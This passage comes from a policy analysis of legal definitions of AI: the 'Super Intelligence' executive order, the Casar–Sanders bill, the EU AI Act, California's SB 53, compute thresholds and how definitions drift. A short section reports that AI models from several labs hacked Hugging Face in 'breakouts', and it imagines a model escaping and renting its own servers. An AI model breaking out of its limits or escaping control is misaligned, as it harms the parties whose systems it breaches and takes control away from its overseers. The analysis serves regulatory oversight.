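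The order also gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a federal definition of SI for Congress, along with any changes to the statutory definition of AI. By early December the White House had apparently published nothing, but the order required him only to submit a draft, not publish it, so one may be circulating inside the government. Wiley expected the proposal to build on Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, in which he argued that SI would bring economic growth and that governments should avoid creating new international bodies to restrain it. Those policy positions don't help much in deciding whether the term covers, for example, a weather forecast.

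Kratsios could propose changing only the name in the 2020 statute, which would keep the scope the same. But many other texts refer to that statute. The Senate bill S. 3952, for example, gives "artificial intelligence" the meaning "given such term" in the 2020 act. If the act no longer contained the term, Congress would have to amend every law that borrows the definition or add a general sentence covering them all. Kratsios could instead propose narrowing the definition to the most advanced systems. That would fit the new name better, but laws that borrow the definition to cover ordinary software might stop covering it.

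### The same word for a banned technology

Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, notes that Trump's new name was already a technical term. "Superintelligence" generally means a hypothetical AI that would surpass human reasoning. The day after Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that uses the word in roughly this sense. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing such systems and get approval before releasing them.

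The two definitions aren't interchangeable. Under the order's definition, the bill would ban Orrin, spam filters and most of the software that federal agencies list as AI. Agencies would have almost nothing to call Super Intelligence if the order used the bill's definition. A judge is unlikely to confuse the two, because a statute's own definition takes priority over a word's use elsewhere. Confusion is more likely outside court. For example, the bill would have the State Department seek international agreements to ban superintelligence, and a foreign diplomat might well ask why the same government runs websites that promote it.

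The bill's own category may also be wider than its name suggests. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but the ban extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Chatbots can already deceive people. Orrin writes code, and if a customer asked it to improve one of its own booking tools, it would arguably be modifying its own functions. Unless the final wording sets a fairly high threshold for each characteristic, a ban aimed at future technology could also cover existing travel assistants.

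### A shared core

A compromise is to share only a base definition, which identifies a broad class of technology and imposes no duties. Each law then adds a unit to regulate (such as a company, model, system or use), a proxy for the risk, and a threshold. A testing law might add the model as its unit, training compute as its proxy and 10^26 operations as its threshold. A hiring law could start from the same base and add the use of AI in hiring as its unit, the weight an employer gives the software's output as its proxy, and a minimum weight as its threshold. S. 3952 takes the first of these steps by borrowing its definition of AI from the 2020 act and then defining an "artificial intelligence model" as a component of an AI system that meets further conditions.

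With a shared core, engineers and lawyers need to learn only one basic vocabulary. Legislators can also argue about the added conditions, where the real policy disagreements are, without having to settle what intelligence is each time. The Supreme Court similarly described "air pollutant" in *Utility Air* as a general term for what an agency may consider regulating.

The base definition of AI sometimes matters, and a drafter can check by deleting it and seeing whether any product's status changes. Deleting it from California's SB 53 would change almost nothing, because hardly anyone uses 10^26 operations to train something that isn't AI. But deleting "AI" from a law on AI used for hiring could extend the law to thousands of spreadsheets, so a dispute over the definition would involve a lot of money.

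### Testing the idea on the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already takes much of the shared-core approach within one statute. It uses an OECD-style definition of an AI system and attaches different rules to different groups of systems. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for systems with high-risk uses. It also requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. Legislators could add a use to the high-risk list or remove one without changing the base definition or the rules on social scoring.

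The first problem is rule-based software. Suppose two employers reject the same applicant. One used a model trained on records of past employees. The other used a points table written by a personnel manager, which added five points for a degree and subtracted ten for a gap in employment. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, whichever method is used. But the recitals exclude systems based on rules that people alone have defined, so the Act probably covers only the first employer's software. Changing the high-risk list wouldn't fix this, because coverage depends on the word "infers" in the base definition.

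Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the recruitment rules. If legislators were mainly worried about opaque software, they had good reason to leave out the points table, since anyone can read it and object to the penalty for a gap in employment. If they were worried about unfair rejections, they should have covered both employers. One of the Act's aims is to protect fundamental rights in general, which suggests they should have covered both.

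The rules on general-purpose AI models fit the pattern less well. A model exists before anyone builds a system with it, so the drafters could not just add conditions to the definition of "AI system". They made "AI model" a second core term in the Act but did not define it.

Borrowing a definition is riskier when another law takes the added conditions as well as the shared base, as the withdrawn AI Liability Directive did with "high-risk". But even sharing only the base can spread a court's decision too widely. If a judge reads "infers" narrowly to spare a small firm expensive testing, another judge may follow that reading under a law where the duties are light and a broad reading would do no harm. Legislators could limit this by stating in each law that the base imposes no duties and that courts should settle doubtful cases by that law's own aims. A strict textualist might ignore the second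 instruction, but would find it harder to ignore than a committee report.

Engineers and regulators would probably gain more from shared definitions of "model" and "system" and a shared method of counting training compute than from a shared definition of "AI". For example, California and the EU could keep compute thresholds that differ by a factor of ten and still agree on whether to count the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training text.

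### Orrin under every regime

| Regime | What it classifies | Orrin's classification | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, base definition | System | AI system | It infers its outputs |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | System, by intended use | High-risk by default under the draft guidelines | Whether Pellworth consistently excludes high-risk uses |
| EU AI Act, model rules | Model and its provider | Original model presumed to pose systemic risk; Pellworth not the provider of a new model | Pellworth's further training used 31% of the original compute, just under a third |
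| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Model and its developer | Frontier model, but probably no frontier developer | Two companies share the 1.05×10^26 operations |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Technology used in a decision | Covered if a customer relies on it to choose staff, but not for booking hotels | Whether the output materially influences a consequential decision |
| US export controls | Item, destination, user and use | Probably EAR99, usually with no licence needed | No entry on the control list, and an acceptable recipient |
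| Utah's electronic transactions act | Program's part in a transaction | Electronic agent when it books without review | Whether the customer approves the booking first |
| Pentagon's weapons directive | Weapon system | Not an autonomous weapon system | It books hotels and writes code |
| EU product liability directive | Product and its manufacturer | Product, with Pellworth as manufacturer | Pellworth supplies software commercially |
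| California's rule on the autonomy defence | Defendant's argument | AI, so Pellworth can't blame its autonomy | A broad, OECD-style definition |
| Utah and Tennessee personhood laws | Legal status | Not a person | Utah's law names AI, and Tennessee's names software too |
| Executive Order 14434 | Wording of federal documents | Super Intelligence | The 2020 statutory definition of AI |
| Casar–Sanders bill | System | Probably not superintelligence | It doesn't exceed human cognition across domains |

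To tell a useful difference from an accidental one, it helps to find two cases that the laws treat differently and look for a reason in the laws' aims. Orrin is an electronic agent when it books a room alone but not when the customer approves the booking first, which makes sense because the definition exists to settle whether a contract can form when nobody has looked at it. Orrin's model is a frontier model in California but has no entry on the export control list, which also makes sense because export officers care more about who receives a model.

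The result for frontier developers looks accidental, since SB 53's aims give no reason why splitting a training run between two companies should remove the duty to report incidents. The odd results of the EU's one-third rule also look accidental. The clash between "Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" is an accident too, though it has been harmless so far.

Some entries are harder to sort. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The difference is deliberate: legislators had much the same danger in mind but disagreed about how cautious to be. A common definition would be more than a drafting change, because it would force them to settle that disagreement, which might be a good thing. Orrin's high-risk status is also partly deliberate, because the Commission wanted to stop vendors from profiting from uses they claim to forbid. It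 is less clear why a product that mostly books hotels should start in the same class as one that ranks job applicants.

### Questions for a drafter

Someone who is thinking of borrowing a definition could work through these questions in order.

1. **Does the borrowed term impose any duty by itself?** If it doesn't, sharing it is fairly safe. If it does, the next two questions matter a great deal.
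2. **Would the same mistake cost about the same under both laws?** A definition that wrongly covers a spreadsheet is tolerable in a law about paying for damage but not in a law that requires a licence.
3. **Will the officials have the necessary facts when they need to decide?** A safety tester can't use a definition that depends on what customers later do with the product.
4. **Does crossing the term out change any product's status?** If it changes nothing, the drafter can leave the term out altogether, as Colorado's legislators did with "artificial intelligence". If it does change something, those products are the ones to discuss before the vote.
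5. **Which companion terms came with the definition?** The drafter should borrow "high-risk" or "frontier developer" only if the new law has the same reason to draw the line there.
6. **Do the two laws have the same aim in different places?** If so, the presumption should favour copying the whole definition, conditions included, unless it has a known gap. A state that now copies California's frontier definition should fix the rule on split training runs first, and send California the amendment.

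## Keeping a category accurate after it becomes law

A state that copies California's frontier definition will have to keep the definition up to date, even if it closes the gap for split training runs. The same wording may fit its purpose when the governor signs it and fit badly three years later.

### How a fixed definition drifts

The most obvious reason a legal category becomes inaccurate is that the technology changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. At that rate, the largest training runs become ten times larger in about 20 months, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year.

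Better training methods put some capable models below the training-compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned of this soon after SB 53 passed.

Both errors can grow at the same time, and moving the threshold makes one of them worse. Raising it to 10^27 would exempt some large but ordinary models, but also more of the efficient and dangerous ones.

Officials can look for this kind of drift by comparing the models that independent tests show to be most capable with the models the law covers. SB 53 would already do poorly, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations. But officials could hardly have known that before Anthropic disclosed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

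Thresholds set in dollars also go out of date, though more slowly. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold is not adjusted for inflation. At 3% inflation, $500 million in ten years will buy what about $372 million buys now, so the law will gradually cover smaller companies. SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed, would have adjusted its dollar amounts every year (California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*).

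Developers may also change their behaviour to stay outside the category. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier-level model below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or let the finished model use much more computation when it answers. SB 53 counts the computation a developer uses for its own fine-tuning, so the first technique works there only if the total stays below the threshold. None of the thresholds the paper examines counts the computation a model uses when it answers.

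It is hard to tell from one model whether its developer was avoiding the threshold or just training efficiently. Across many models, efficient training should produce compute totals scattered over a wide range. If a large share fell between 9×10^25 and 10^26 and almost none just above, some developers would probably be staying below a regulatory threshold on purpose, as Nvidia seems to have done with the H20 chip. But a dozen frontier models a year may be too few to show such a pattern, so an official might also need to see the developers' training plans.

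The remaining cause is that lawmakers copy thresholds from earlier rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the compute thresholds in American bills to President Biden's 2023 order. President Trump revoked that order, but three state laws still use its threshold. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses it for another purpose, as one of several signs that an AI company is big enough to regulate. The measure would let a commission adjust the threshold, so two California laws that started with the same number could end up with different ones.

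A text search for "10^26" would find most copies of the threshold. It would miss laws that refer to California's definition by section number, and those are the laws that an amendment to the definition could change without anybody noticing.

### Who may change the definition

Legislators can update the category themselves, delegate updates to an agency, or write a definition that adjusts automatically. The choice affects how fast the category can change, who is accountable for the change, and how easily the companies it covers can influence the result (a problem known as regulatory capture).

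| Method | Speed | Accountability | Openness to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Several months at least | The Commission decides, and Parliament or the Council can block it | Moderate, since companies can lobby the Commission but other institutions review its work |
| EU relative definition | Immediate in principle | Weak, because the standard moves without a decision | Moderate, through the choice of tests and the timing of releases |
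| California's yearly recommendations | A year or more | Strong, because elected legislators vote | High, since opponents only have to stop a bill |
| Designation of one model | Weeks or months | Fairly strong if the regulator gives reasons and the company can appeal | High in each case, because one company has so much at stake |
| Definition from a US standards body | Potentially months | Depends on who must approve it | High if the body relies on companies for expertise and access |

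Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the Act's thresholds by delegated act, a measure it issues under powers the Act gives it. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Act names improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to amend the thresholds, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. At the end of August 2026, the compute threshold was still 10^25. That isn't necessarily neglect, since the Commission had gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only that month.

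Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This relative definition needs no amendment to stay current, because the standard rises whenever a company records a better result. But it makes planning difficult, since a developer starting a year-long training run would have to predict what its competitors will have achieved by the end. And if a laboratory kept its best model internal, the standard would stay below the true frontier unless the Commission knew about that model. In practice, the compute threshold spares most developers these problems, so the EU still depends on a fixed number.

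California originally considered giving an agency more power. SB 1047 would have required the agency to update the bill's category by regulation every year, with a board's approval, and kept the old definition in force until the first regulation replaced it. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of this power among the changes legislators made to answer the bill's opponents.

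The remaining way to update the category is a yearly review by the Department of Technology, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the department recommends changes, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the legislature can adopt them. If a problem appeared in January 2026, the department could report it a year later, the governor could sign a bill that autumn, and the amendment would normally take effect in January 2028. If compute kept doubling every six months, the largest training runs would be sixteen times larger by then. Legislators have a good reason to keep control over who has legal duties, but this process is slow for a category that changes so quickly.

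When a general rule misses a model, the quickest remedy is to designate that model individually. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and the provider can ask it to reconsider after six months. The US letter restricting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was faster still, but it gave other developers no criterion they could apply to their own models, and it lasted only weeks. Designation works best as a supplement to a general category, with published reasons that other companies can use to judge whether their models might be designated too.

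The Center for Data Innovation proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. CAISI has more relevant expertise than a legislature, and one federal definition could keep state definitions from diverging. But the proposal calls for consulting the private sector, and companies could gain influence over the definition because they would have much more to offer in those discussions than most critics of the industry. Congress could limit that influence by requiring CAISI to publish its evidence and get the Commerce Secretary's approval for each change.

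Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a regulator could easily keep a model-based category current, which is one of their reasons for regulating companies based on their research spending instead. A spending threshold would need adjusting less often, because a developer that finds a more efficient training method usually spends the savings on more research.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

In the past, a US agency could also update a definition by reinterpreting it. Under *Chevron* (1984), federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

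The Court said that a statute may still expressly authorise an agency to give meaning to a term. One of its examples was an exemption in the federal wage law for people who provide companionship to those unable to care for themselves, which lets the Labor Secretary define the terms. Nicholas Garcia goes too far when he writes, in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, that because of the ruling lawmakers can "no longer confer this responsibility" on agencies.

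Suppose Congress required testing of "highly capable models" and said nothing more. If the Commerce Department interpreted this to mean any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a court could reject that number and substitute its own reading. If Congress instead told the department to set the threshold by regulation, taking account of training compute, spending and tested abilities, a court would mainly ask whether the department had followed those instructions and explained its choice. Congress must still give the agency some guiding principle, so a law that only told it to "regulate whatever AI seems dangerous" would be legally risky.

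California legislators dropped the Attorney General's power to update SB 53 for political reasons. *Loper Bright* did not prevent them from granting that power, because the ruling concerns federal courts and federal agencies.

### When one amendment changes two laws

The other legal limit applies to definitions borrowed from another law. Lawyers call a reference to another law static if it ignores later amendments and dynamic if it includes them. Static references go out of date. Dynamic references avoid this problem, but they let whoever amends the original law change the borrowing law too. If Oregon adopted California's definition "as amended", California's legislators would decide which companies Oregon regulates. Courts in some states treat such arrangements as an unlawful transfer of legislative power.

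The same thing can happen inside one state. SB 53 is a realistic example because it created two sets of rules. The safety rules are in the Business and Professions Code, while a chapter of the Labor Code protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a danger. That chapter takes its definition of "frontier developer" from the safety rules by cross-reference, and under California's codes such a reference generally includes later amendments.

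Suppose that in 2028 the legislature raises the compute threshold to 10^27 operations because too many companies are filing transparency reports. A company whose largest model took 3×10^26 operations is no longer a frontier developer, so it can stop filing, as the legislators intended. But SB 53's chapter of the Labor Code also stops applying to the company. An engineer there who warns the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger loses that chapter's protection against retaliation, although nobody has amended the Labor Code or argued that the engineer needed less protection. California's general whistleblower law would still cover reports of illegal conduct, but unlike the SB 53 chapter, it may not cover warnings about dangers that break no law.

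Copying the definition would have avoided this problem but caused others. The Labor Code chapter has its own definition of "critical safety incident", which already differs from the one in the safety rules. If someone steals a model's weights and this causes only property damage, the incident can count under the Labor Code but not under the corresponding part of the safety rules. If the legislature added computer break-ins to the safety rules alone, a company might have to report one to the state, but an employee whose only job was to prevent them might not qualify for the special protection.

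Legislators can deal with both problems by listing every law that uses a definition before amending it, then stating in the amendment how the change affects each law. In this example, they could raise the threshold for transparency reports and keep the old one for whistleblowers.

SB 53 lets California benefit from federal updates without automatically accepting a weaker standard. The Department of Technology must recommend alignment with a federal definition, but only as far as this fits the state law's purposes. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule that is roughly as strict as California's or stricter, but must withdraw that option if the federal rule stops meeting the law's conditions.

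### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and that none of these incidents triggered the law's reporting duty. The public learned about the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

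The main problem was the requirement of actual harm for most reportable incidents, rather than the compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had listed that requirement among the concessions to the bill's opponents. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the bill's author, considers the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake. The yearly review might not have caught the problem, because the department has to reassess only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not "critical safety incident", the definition that failed in the first year.

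In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The requirement would cover the Hugging Face hack, and OpenAI deserves credit for asking for a stricter version of a law it had opposed. But the wording fits that hack rather closely, so it might not cover a model that escaped and rented its own servers without stealing anything confidential.

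In a Carnegie report published in November, Ziosi and others write that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. Officials who learn about AI mainly through mandatory reports will hear little about the companies and incidents that the definitions exclude, so the reports can make a narrow category look adequate. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but doesn't require it.

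The November recommendations from the Governor of California would also widen incident reporting and let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would add a regulatory category based on what a company does internally. That category would need careful drafting, because "without human input" could exclude a laboratory where one engineer approves whatever the model proposes.

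### Checks for a yearly review

A reviewer could do most of the following with a small staff, though some of it requires access to developers' records.

1. Compare the most capable models with the models the law covers, and look into every mismatch. The reviewer should also ask what computation the models use when they answer, since two models on the same side of the line may differ greatly in what they can do.
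2. Look for models just below a threshold. If there are several, ask for the training plans and check whether the developers changed them for technical reasons.
3. Collect serious incidents from news reports, researchers and company statements, then see which ones the law required anyone to report. In 2026, this would have exposed the gap in SB 53 within days of the Hugging Face disclosure.
4. Search for every law that copies or refers to the definition, and work out what a proposed amendment would do to each.
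5. Review the companion terms and the dollar amounts along with the main definition.
6. Classify the same set of products every year, including awkward ones such as Orrin. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, Orrin's model would stop being a frontier model without any change to the model itself. The reviewer should be able to explain why that result serves the law's purpose, and should question the amendment if nobody can.
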